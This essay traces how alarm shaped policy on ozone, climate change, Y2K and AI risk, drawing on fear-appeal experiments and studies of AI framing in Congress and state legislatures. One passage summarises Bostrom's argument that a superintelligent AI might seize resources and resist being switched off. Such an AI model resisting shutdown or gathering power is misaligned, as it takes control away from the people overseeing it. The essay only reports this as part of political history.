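In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Satellite maps showed the loss as a large blotch over the continent, and people began to call it the ozone hole. The name is a metaphor for what the encyclopedia entry *Ozone Hole* (2019) describes as a seasonal thinning. In September 1987, 24 governments and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The United States Senate approved it unanimously. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production and set up a fund to help poorer countries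 comply.

### Why governments acted on ozone

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) that people understood the ozone problem because it fitted metaphors they already knew from popular culture, such as the shields in science fiction that keep out deadly rays. He also called the threat a "hot crisis" because the risk seemed immediate, concrete and relevant to everyday life. He thought climate change neither fitted such familiar metaphors nor seemed like a hot crisis.

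The image stuck, though people did not always learn the right thing from it. According to *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, eight in ten Spaniards wrongly believed that the hole was the key physical cause of climate change. The image also cannot explain why Americans gave up CFC sprays, which they did a decade before anyone had heard of a hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the Montreal talks did not rely on the hole, because scientists had not yet established its cause. Scientists announced strong evidence against CFCs a couple of weeks after the signing. The hole probably did more to speed up the later, stricter agreements than to produce the first one.

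Skin cancer mattered from the beginning. It was familiar, and the people most at risk were fair-skinned voters in the rich countries that made most of the CFCs. In May 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, Reagan's interior secretary, had suggested that people rely on hats, sunglasses and sun cream instead of a treaty. The ridicule that followed weakened those in the administration who opposed an agreement. Reagan himself had skin cancer on his nose, though we can only guess how much that influenced him. Physics Today's *Does Reagan’s cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012) summarised a later newspaper article in which Sunstein argued that the avoided cancers alone were enough to justify action in Reagan's eyes.

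In the longer 2007 article, Sunstein used estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from deaths avoided over the following century and more. He put the US cost of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, at about $325 billion and the US benefits at about $12 billion. These figures depend heavily on how one values deaths and harvests in the distant future, and Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objected that cost–benefit analysis can't meaningfully be applied to climate change. But the gap between the treaties is so large that Montreal would remain the better bargain for the United States under almost any assumptions.

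The other large difference was in the producers. DuPont, the biggest, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. It had looked into substitutes in the 1970s and shelved them because they would cost more than CFCs and nobody would buy them without regulation. By 1986 it expected American rules, since an environmental group had sued the government to get them. An international limit would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors and create a market for the substitutes. The company came out in favour of such a limit in September 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol. The companies that would lose CFC sales were well placed to sell the substitutes, although people sometimes overstate how ready these were.

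British people read about the same science and the same cancers as Americans, yet their government, which was close to the country's own CFC producer, was among the most reluctant in Europe to limit CFCs. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008), summarising Sunstein's argument, points out that the United States led on ozone and generally opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain resisted the ozone limits and supported the climate ones. The way campaigners described the two problems can't explain this reversal. Differences in what each country expected to gain or lose explain it better, although alarm about ozone did get the subject onto the agenda and made it embarrassing to oppose a treaty.

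### Climate change after 1988

On 23 June 1988, a very hot day in Washington during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent confident the recent warming was not natural variation. His testimony made front pages. That August George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change the same year, and in 1992 they signed a framework treaty with no binding limits on emissions.

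Attention has risen and fallen ever since. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming was 35 per cent in 1989, 40 per cent in 2000 and 26 per cent in 2004. It reached 41 per cent in 2007, after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, fell to 25 per cent in 2011, and rose to 45 per cent in 2017. Even at the peaks, very few people named the environment as the country's most important problem. News coverage similarly spiked around the Copenhagen summit of December 2009, slumped afterwards, and reached new highs around 2019 and 2021.

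Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins tried to explain these movements in *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), using 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010. Political leaders' statements and votes had the largest effect on public concern, and the state of the economy also mattered. Extreme weather had no detectable effect, and new scientific information had very little. These findings may not hold for other countries or periods.

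Even with steady attention, climate change would have been a much harder policy problem than ozone. Magraw stresses that a far broader set of activities causes it and that dealing with it takes a far wider range of measures. A handful of chemical companies made CFCs, while almost every business and household burned fossil fuels, and in 1988 nobody could sell them a substitute at a similar price.

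### How the issue became partisan

Climate change was less partisan in the 1990s than it later became. In July 1997, while the Kyoto Protocol was being negotiated, the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. George W. Bush cited the vote when he rejected the protocol in 2001. In the late 1990s, roughly half of the voters in each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, 76 per cent of Democrats and 42 per cent of Republicans said so.

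There are two main explanations. The first is an organised campaign by coal, oil and manufacturing companies, which faced large losses from limits on carbon. From about 1990, they and conservative think tanks paid for advertising, reports and sceptical experts who disputed the science. The second is that voters followed partisan cues. President Clinton promoted the issue heavily in the autumn of 1997, before the Kyoto talks. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser surveyed Americans before and after that autumn's debate for *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate About Global Warming* (2000). They found little change on average, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans had not. Gore, the Democratic candidate in 2000, then became the best-known messenger on the subject.

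Merkley and Stecula compared the two explanations in *Party Cues in the News* (2021), which tracks decades of American news coverage alongside opinion. Sceptics and think tanks appeared in the news much less often than Democratic politicians, and Republican scepticism tended to grow after coverage of Democrats. They interpreted this as Republicans reacting against the other party's leaders. This doesn't rule out the industry campaign's influence, because companies and think tanks also tried to sway Republican politicians directly, through donations, briefings and the threat of a primary challenge. Both explanations also fit the fact that Republicans who know more about politics and science are, if anything, more sceptical about climate change, since they are the most likely to know their party's position.

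The split decided what Congress could do. A bill to cap emissions passed the House in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour, but never came to a vote in the Senate. Congress then passed no large climate law until 2022, when it approved roughly $370 billion for clean energy. Supporters called the law the Inflation Reduction Act and spent much of their time talking about factories and household bills. No Republican voted for it, and a Republican Congress cut back many of its tax credits in 2025.

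Alarm met less resistance in Britain, where the main parties broadly agreed on the science. In the spring of 2019 schoolchildren went on strike, the group Extinction Rebellion blocked roads in London, and Parliament declared a climate emergency. In June the government made it a legal duty to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. The protests helped, but the government had already asked its official advisers for a net-zero plan the previous October, and they delivered it in May. This closely fit Kingdon's idea of a policy window, since the proposal was ready when the pressure came.

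### Experiments on frightening messages

Campaigners have long argued about whether frightening people about the climate makes them act or makes them stop listening. The psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave the best-known evidence for the second view in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They proposed that many people need to believe the world is just, orderly and stable. News of a catastrophe that will hurt innocent children threatens that belief, and denying the catastrophe is one way to protect it.

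In one experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical after the dire ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes a second experiment, with 45 online participants. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", while the rest unscrambled sentences saying that it often doesn't. All of them watched frightening videos about warming. Those given the reassuring sentences ended up more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

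Twenty-odd people per group is very few for an effect like this, and the second experiment had no hopeful video for comparison. Feinberg and Willer themselves later described the original studies as underpowered, meaning too small to give reliable results, in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), which proposed new versions with 6,860 people in total. Evidence that threatening messages work has also been fragile. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated their own earlier experiment, in which a threatening message about climate change had made young adults see more risk and intend to do more activism. Neither effect appeared when they repeated it.

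Health psychologists have studied fear for much longer. The most influential account is Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (1992), in which people who receive a frightening message first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think it would and they could, they try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. Otherwise they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, deciding that the message is exaggerated or resenting whoever sent it. In this model, more fear is useful only as long as people's sense of efficacy matches it.

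In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues tested this and several rival theories in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments. They combined 248 samples with 27,372 people. In each sample, some people got a frightening message and others got a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages raised scores on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, which means the average person who got one would score higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

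Messages that told people they could act, or that acting would help, had an effect of 0.43, while messages without such statements had an effect of 0.21. This supports a weak version of Witte's model, in which efficacy makes fear more persuasive, and contradicts the strong version, in which fear without efficacy backfires. Several other results are relevant to campaigners:

- Going from moderate to high fear added nothing (an effect of −0.05). Only 21 samples allowed this comparison, but it suggests a plateau.
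- Messages that stressed both how bad the danger was and the listener's own risk had an effect of 0.39, against 0.23 for those that stressed only how bad it was.
- Fear worked about twice as well for something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, as for something they have to keep doing, such as exercising.

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that there are no identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. That conclusion is about averages across categories of study, and individual experiments vary widely. In one experiment on anti-smoking messages, the effect was 0.81 when the message strongly conveyed that quitting was possible and −0.01 when it did not. Most of the experiments were also about health, where worried people can usually do something to protect themselves. Only 13 samples concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24, with a margin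 of error that nearly reached zero.

The largest test on climate change itself is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), by Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and many colleagues. It was a "megastudy", an experiment that compares many approaches on the same measures. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven exercises that experts had proposed, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of warming. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a fact about food and emissions on social media, and effort. The effort task was tedious. Participants could screen up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page completed.

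The gloomy message increased sharing the most, by 12.1 per cent. But people who read it put in less effort, completing fewer pages than the control group. It also seemed to reduce support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change or were unsure about it. Other exercises did best on the remaining measures, though the gains were small. Making climate change feel closer raised belief by 2.3 per cent, and writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support by 2.6 per cent. None of the eleven increased tree planting.

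The exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so some people may have run out of patience with the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five exercises increased planting, but the gloomy message did not. A separate analysis by political outlook, *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, covered 51,224 participants in 60 countries. Conservatives believed in climate change less than liberals did and supported climate policy less, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many trees they planted. What people say about a danger is therefore an unreliable guide to what they will do about it.

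A later American megastudy looked at collective action, which is closer to what most campaigns want. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that the study tested 17 approaches on 31,324 people and that positive messages did best.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different things in different people. Fear gets attention, and sharing a post takes little more than that. People who take on tedious or costly work also need to think it will achieve something, and most know that their own contribution to stopping climate change is tiny. Health messages do well in these studies because a smoker who quits gets most of the benefit. A frightening message also gives people who already accept the danger more reason to care, while doubters can dismiss it as exaggeration. The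 just-world effect may be real, but the evidence for it is too weak to treat it as a major part of the explanation.

Ozone fits this account well. The danger was personal, people could start by buying a different deodorant, and doing so visibly affected the companies concerned. A warning that AI could kill everyone is closer to the climate case, or worse, because most listeners can't respond with anything as simple as switching deodorants. Their options are mostly political, such as supporting a specific bill.

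### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Another objection to alarm is that as people worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber called this the "finite pool of worry". In a study that Grist (2010) describes, Argentine farmers rated their worries about politics, weather and the economy, then saw a forecast of a bad season. They became more worried about the climate and less about politics, although nothing in politics had changed. Grist also reports that Americans searched less for "global warming" when unemployment rose, and that Californians in counties with rising unemployment were less likely to choose the environment as the most important policy issue. According to Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Weber used this idea to explain why concern about climate change dipped after the September 2001 attacks and during the 2008 financial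 crisis.

Most of this evidence does not measure worry, however. Web searches measure attention, and the question about the most important issue measures salience, which can fall while people stay just as worried.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much better test, because a huge new worry arrived everywhere within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of British people in April 2019, and surveyed 1,858 of them again in June 2020, during lockdown (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, 2021). Three of four measures of how serious they thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, about the danger to their own families, fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent said climate change and 33 per cent said COVID-19. Yet on Twitter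 the share of British posts that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent to 0.064 per cent.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 spread, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. Weber, a co-author, was testing her own hypothesis and reported that it did poorly. In an earlier presentation, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), the same team reported that people who grew more worried about the virus also tended to grow more worried about climate change. They suggested that attention is finite but that worry spreads from one threat to another.

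The pandemic may have been an unusually favourable case for climate concern. Like climate change, it was a global danger that scientists had warned about. Some people also saw the two as related, although Sisco and colleagues found that this did not fully explain the result. Other kinds of crisis may affect concern differently. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed and cites work in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts. Attention can also affect worry. In experiments that CU Boulder (2020) describes, briefly directing people's attention to an environmental risk made it seem more frightening and more worth dealing with. A long spell out of the news could therefore eventually reduce concern, even if a few months do not.

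Because attention is limited, a crisis can push an issue off the policy agenda even if people stay worried about it. It is less clear that campaigners who warn about one danger reduce concern about another. Critics have claimed that warnings about AI causing human extinction draw concern away from its present harms, and researchers have since tested that claim.

### The year-2000 problem

Alarm can also succeed so well that it later looks foolish. From the 1960s onwards, many programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so some computers would treat 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s, experts warned that banks, power grids, hospitals and air traffic control might fail together on 1 January 2000. More alarmed commentators predicted riots and told people to store food.

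The warning about the Year 2000 computer bug had nearly everything that warnings about climate change lacked. The deadline was fixed, engineers could demonstrate the fault by setting a computer's clock forward, and the remedy was tedious but well understood. The owner of a system paid for the repair and also suffered if the system failed, so companies did not have to wait for others to act. In the United States, President Clinton appointed a national coordinator in 1998, and Congress passed laws to encourage companies to share information and to limit lawsuits. Estimates of worldwide spending on the problem run to several hundred billion dollars.

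Very little went wrong when the date changed to 2000. Ground processing for an American spy satellite system failed for a few days, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. A Senate committee called its final report *Crisis Averted*, but many people decided there had never been a crisis, and "Y2K" became shorthand for expert panic.

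In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare came through about as well as those that had spent heavily, and concluded that much of the money was wasted. Defenders of the effort reply that the countries that spent least also depended less on computers, and that late starters benefited from software that large suppliers had already repaired. Both can be partly right. Programmers fixed many faults that would have caused serious trouble, but managers who feared being sued also paid to check a great deal of equipment that was fine. It is uncertain how much of the spending was necessary, because no one could observe what would have happened without the repairs.

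Ozone scientists have had better evidence to defend their warning, because they can measure the fall in stratospheric chlorine and calculate what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066. Critics have nonetheless treated the limited damage as a sign that the warning was a false alarm. *Doomsday Déjà vu*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, about a decade after the Montreal Protocol, argued that ozone depletion had turned out far less serious than scientists first said, and that governments should therefore be wary of the Kyoto Protocol.

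## AI as innovation, rivalry and ethics, 2014–2022

People who warned in 2014 that AI might wipe out humanity could not support their warnings with measurements, as ozone scientists eventually could, because the machines they feared did not exist yet. By November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, they had won over readers, celebrities and donors but very few legislators. Politicians who discussed AI at all mostly talked about growth, China, and ethical problems such as biased software and lost privacy.

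### A book, some open letters and some money

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known text of the existential-risk framing. Bostrom argued that people might be unable to control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, so it could destroy humanity without any malice. Small groups had made similar arguments since about 2000, but now famous people took them up. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that AI could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk compared developing it to summoning a demon.

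In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new American charity, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including many leading AI researchers. The letter did not mention extinction, which probably made it easier to sign. Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research. The foundation Open Philanthropy later gave much more, including $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group that worked largely on China, computer chips and national security. Open Philanthropy was worried about catastrophe, but the expertise it funded was most obviously useful to officials concerned about China.

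Officials listened politely to warnings about extinction but did little in response. In October 2016 President Obama's advisers concluded in a report on the future of AI that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it early. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, replied that he still didn't see what regulation Musk wanted beyond slowing down. Musk suggested that the government start by learning more about AI. Cress and Snow had seen the same weakness in the less successful homeless organisations, which had a complaint but didn't ask for anything specific.

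California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018. One of these 23 guidelines, which came from a 2017 conference of AI researchers and others, was to plan for catastrophic and existential risks. The resolution had no legal force. The British government wrote in its 2021 AI strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously, but most of the strategy was about growth.

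### Which framings got laws and budgets

The innovation and competition framings did much better. In July 2017 China's government announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American officials cited the plan for years afterwards. President Trump signed an order in February 2019 to give AI research priority, and in January 2021 Congress enacted a national AI programme as part of the annual defence bill. In July 2022 it approved about $52 billion for the American chip industry, by 64 votes to 33 in the Senate and 243 to 187 in the House. That October the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. This resembles what Culpepper called quiet politics, since few voters followed these decisions, and defence officials and chip companies already had access to legislators and wanted compatible policies.

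Concern about AI ethics led to plenty of discussion but fewer laws. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial software for identifying a person's sex from a photograph was wrong for up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The next year, San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition. But a 2019 bill in Congress to make companies check their automated systems for bias never came to a vote. The European Union went further in 2021, proposing an AI law with strict rules for uses such as hiring and credit.

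The American political scientist Daniel Schiff, in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, found that broad statements about ethics in federal policy often did not lead to specific proposals. He suggested that the available proposals seemed technically unworkable or clashed with officials' values, and that some agencies lacked the authority to adopt them. In Kingdon's terms, ethics had reached the problem stream, but the policy stream held few usable proposals. Schiff's dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), adds that officials' attention to ethics was partly superficial, and that they tended to treat ethics as part of their concerns about growth and geopolitical competition.

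### Did Congress follow the public?

In these years, many governments, companies and campaigners said the public should help decide AI policy, particularly on ethics. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether Congress was following the public. He collected public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, tweets about AI by members of Congress, and *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He searched them for words typical of three frames: innovation ("growth", "invest"), competition ("China", "arms race") and ethics ("bias", "privacy", "harm"). A tweet or article could count towards several frames or none.

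| | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 925,642 (19%) | 242,804 (5%) | 189,640 (4%) |
| Tweets from Congress | 1,477 | 417 (28%) | 413 (28%) | 187 (13%) |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 5,170 (90%) | 3,921 (68%) | 3,957 (69%) |

The newspaper's percentages are high mainly because a long article has many more chances than a tweet to include one of the words.

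The ethics frame roughly matches the present-harms framing, but its word list also included "safe", "threat", "humanity" and "human control", so a tweet warning of extinction would often have counted as ethics, along with complaints about facial recognition. Schiff did not measure the existential-risk framing separately, although in 2017 the Department of Homeland Security had listed "Threat to Humanity" as one of seven common ways of describing AI. The innovation list included "augment", so early talk of augmentation would have counted as innovation.

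Members of Congress paid little attention to AI from 2017 to 2019. Roughly one in 750 of their 1.1 million or so tweets was about AI, and fewer than half of the members who tweeted ever mentioned it. But ethics quickly grew from almost none of their AI tweets in early 2017 to about half by late 2019, overtaking innovation, and competition grew from almost none to about a quarter. Among the public, the share for ethics rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent.

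To test whether one group influenced another, Schiff counted messages by week. Simply correlating the counts would be misleading, because two series that both grow over time will look related even if they have nothing to do with each other. He therefore used a regression with what statisticians call ARIMA errors:

Cₜ = β₀ + β₁Pₜ + εₜ

Here Cₜ is the number of tweets from Congress in week t, Pₜ is the number from the public in the same week, and β₁ is the relationship he wanted to estimate. The error term εₜ is everything else. The ARIMA part allows this week's error to depend on earlier ones, and in most of the models Schiff also worked with week-to-week changes, which removes a shared trend. He then calculated how many more tweets Congress sent in weeks when the public's tweets were one standard deviation higher:

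| Frame | Extra tweets from Congress that week | Increase over baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of one. By that standard, Congress moved with the public on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. When Schiff reversed the test, higher activity in Congress was associated with only about 2 per cent more AI tweets from the public.

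This model can't show who moved first, because it compares the same week. Schiff therefore also used a vector autoregression, which predicts each group's messages from all three groups' messages in the previous two weeks. For Congress, it looks like this:

Cₜ = a + b₁Cₜ₋₁ + b₂Cₜ₋₂ + c₁Pₜ₋₁ + c₂Pₜ₋₂ + d₁Nₜ₋₁ + d₂Nₜ₋₂ + eₜ

N stands for *New York Times* articles, and all the variables are weekly changes. If the c terms help to predict Congress's tweets after the b terms have accounted for its own past tweeting, public attention came first. As before, a jump in public tweets preceded a rise in Congress's tweets about AI overall and about innovation, but not about ethics or competition. Earlier public tweets accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and earlier newspaper articles for another 4 to 5 per cent.

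Schiff warned that these results do not prove causation. A product launch or a scandal could prompt the public to tweet on Monday and Congress on Thursday without either influencing the other, and his models did not include such events. The evidence on timing also weakened when he reran the first model with only the public's tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier. The effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant, and other tests also suggested that the same-week relationship mattered most. The "public" in the study was people who used the hashtag #AI, who were probably younger, better educated and more often male than other Americans.

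The difference between the innovation and ethics estimates is only 0.2 tweets a week, and the p-values imply a margin of error of nearly 0.4 on each, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In a hand-checked sample, the word list also missed about 30 per cent of the public's ethics tweets, compared with 5 per cent of its innovation tweets, and such errors usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. The data therefore provide no good evidence that the public was pushing Congress towards ethics in these years, though it may have been doing so a little. Tweets about a subject are also weak evidence of legislation on it.

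### Emails to state legislators

Experiments give better evidence about cause, because researchers can randomly assign who gets which message. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023) describes three kinds of email: one with a story, one with expert information, and a control with background on the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics and society. The competition story was about the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

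They measured engagement by whether someone in the office clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI for state legislators. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Stories did about as well as expert information, even though the subject is technical and officials often say they need more expertise on it.

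These are relative increases, so if 6 per cent of the control group had engaged, a 34 per cent increase would mean about 8 per cent. A click also shows only that somebody, possibly an assistant, was curious, not how the legislator would vote. Still, most proposals fail to get even this much attention, since legislators ignore most of what people send them.

The ethical version did as well as the economic one, and Schiff and Schiff write that this was true regardless of party. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond, as were those in better-staffed legislatures. The ethical version's success seems to conflict with the tweets, where the public had no clear influence on ethics, but both results make sense if legislators were interested in ethics and learned about it mainly from experts, journalists and each other. Neither framing had an obvious advantage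 with legislators who had barely thought about AI. The experiment did not include a message about extinction, so it does not show how one would have done.

### Why early bills drew votes from both parties

State legislatures passed a few AI laws in this period, often with support from both parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), tried to explain why, using a survey and a close reading of debates in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They propose four triggers that can make a new issue partisan:

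- How people define the problem, especially if they connect it to an existing party dispute.
- Which policy tools they propose, from simple disclosure to formal regulation.
- Who takes part in the debate, such as companies, civil rights groups or academics.
- Which existing policy area, or "subsystem", the issue ends up in, with its familiar experts, lobbyists and arguments.

The survey went to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 from 44 states replied. About 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 96 per cent wanted AI to be carefully managed. 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than not too difficult to address. Only 2 per cent of those surveyed replied, so the sample probably over-represents legislators who were already interested in AI. It also includes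 only about 43 Democrats, so the lack of a statistically significant difference between the parties is weak evidence that they agreed.

The parties did differ on more specific questions. Among Democrats, 67 per cent favoured formal regulation, while 38 per cent of Republicans did. Half of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans, and the gap on autonomous weapons was similar. The two parties' answers were close on self-driving cars and online recommendations, which neither party had adopted as its own issue.

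Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk assessment is the clearest example of the first trigger. Courts use risk assessment software to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Greg Chaney, a Republican, introduced a bill that required the software to be free from bias. Some legislators denied that there was any racial bias, and a defence lawyers' representative said the existing bail system was the real injustice. Chaney then dropped the bias requirement and argued that people should at least be able to see how the software worked. The amended bill passed unanimously.

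In Illinois, support for regulating AI in hiring varied with the policy tool. In 2019 legislators from both parties voted to require employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later they passed a requirement that employers who relied only on AI to select applicants for in-person interviews report the applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans voted against it, although it contained no enforcement provisions. Race had also become more prominent in the debate, so the policy tool was not the only thing that had changed.

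In 2021, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported a Colorado bill to make insurers test their AI systems for discrimination. Insurers, agents and chambers of commerce opposed it, and it passed on a party-line vote. The next year, some of the Republicans who had voted against it supported a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour of that bill, and only a security trade association and the facial recognition company Clearview AI testified against it. The companies that sold the technology did not yet have experienced lobbyists or reliable allies among their customers, and a representative of the state's police chiefs favoured a pause on new purchases.

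Business interests could also lead Republicans to support regulation. A trade association for bail insurers helped draft the Idaho bill, because its members would lose money if courts used software to release more people without bail. Jacobson and colleagues think established industries under threat from AI were often better at lobbying than the new companies threatening them.

They call the deliberate use of the fourth trigger "subsystem shopping", in which advocates attach a new issue to whichever policy area gives them the best chance. This differs from the search for a favourable venue that Baumgartner and Jones described, in which critics of nuclear power went to courts and rival committees. In subsystem shopping, a bill can stay in the same committee while its sponsors change what people understand it to be about. In Idaho, a civil liberties lawyer described a dispute over the state's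 use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The example helped turn a criminal justice bill into one about government use of AI, and interested legislators who had opposed the bill. In Colorado, combining schools with policing helped keep facial recognition out of the usual argument about crime.

Some of this agreement was shallow. Democrats could vote for a disclosure rule as a first step towards tougher regulation, while Republicans could vote for the same rule to show approval of the technology and avoid anything stricter. Jacobson and colleagues call this a pseudo-consensus. It would tend to break down once someone proposed the next step, and they see signs that it did after 2022, when AI companies became better organised and states considered broader rules.

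Their explanation is plausible, but the effects of the four triggers can't be separated in these cases, because the problem, the witnesses and the policy area all changed between Colorado's insurance bill and its facial recognition bill. They also studied only bills that passed, so they may have missed proposals that partisan conflict killed early. The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi and colleagues studied state votes up to 2022 and found that Democrats were more likely to support consumer protections on AI, which suggests that the familiar party divide had already begun to appear. Parinandi told the Niskanen Center, for *Making AI policy*, that the study was already dated because AI had changed so much. The change has been slower among voters. As late as March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies.

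Extinction barely came up in state AI policy. Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators about policing, jobs, weapons, self-driving cars and online recommendations, but not about losing control of AI. They counted 19 state AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. Six regulated particular uses, most of the others promoted the technology or set up bodies to study it, and none was aimed at catastrophic risk. When ChatGPT appeared, neither party had a settled position on the existential-risk framing, but the framing's advocates had no tested bill to offer.

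## Extinction warnings reach governments and meet a backlash, 2023 to mid-2025

In March 2023, four months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI released a much more capable model, GPT-4. By that autumn, the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission had read an extinction warning aloud in major speeches, and the US president had ordered companies to report on models that might evade human control or pose other dangers. Very little of this put duties on AI companies, and the US order lasted less than fifteen months.

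### Words and obligations in 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter combined several framings of AI risk: machines spreading propaganda, the automation of fulfilling jobs, and the loss of control of civilisation. It also proposed government measures, such as setting up a regulator, tracking large pools of computing power and making developers liable for harm. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused and no government ordered a pause.

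Many Americans supported a pause, but most did not worry much about AI. In a poll of 2,444 US adults that April, the research group Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent in favour of a pause and 25 per cent against. It also found that 70 per cent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI roughly as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. But 72 per cent said that in daily life they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all, and 4 per cent picked AI as the likeliest cause of human extinction, compared with 42 per cent for nuclear war. Because the public broadly supported action but gave AI little thought day to day, politicians could echo the warnings and do nothing more at little political risk.

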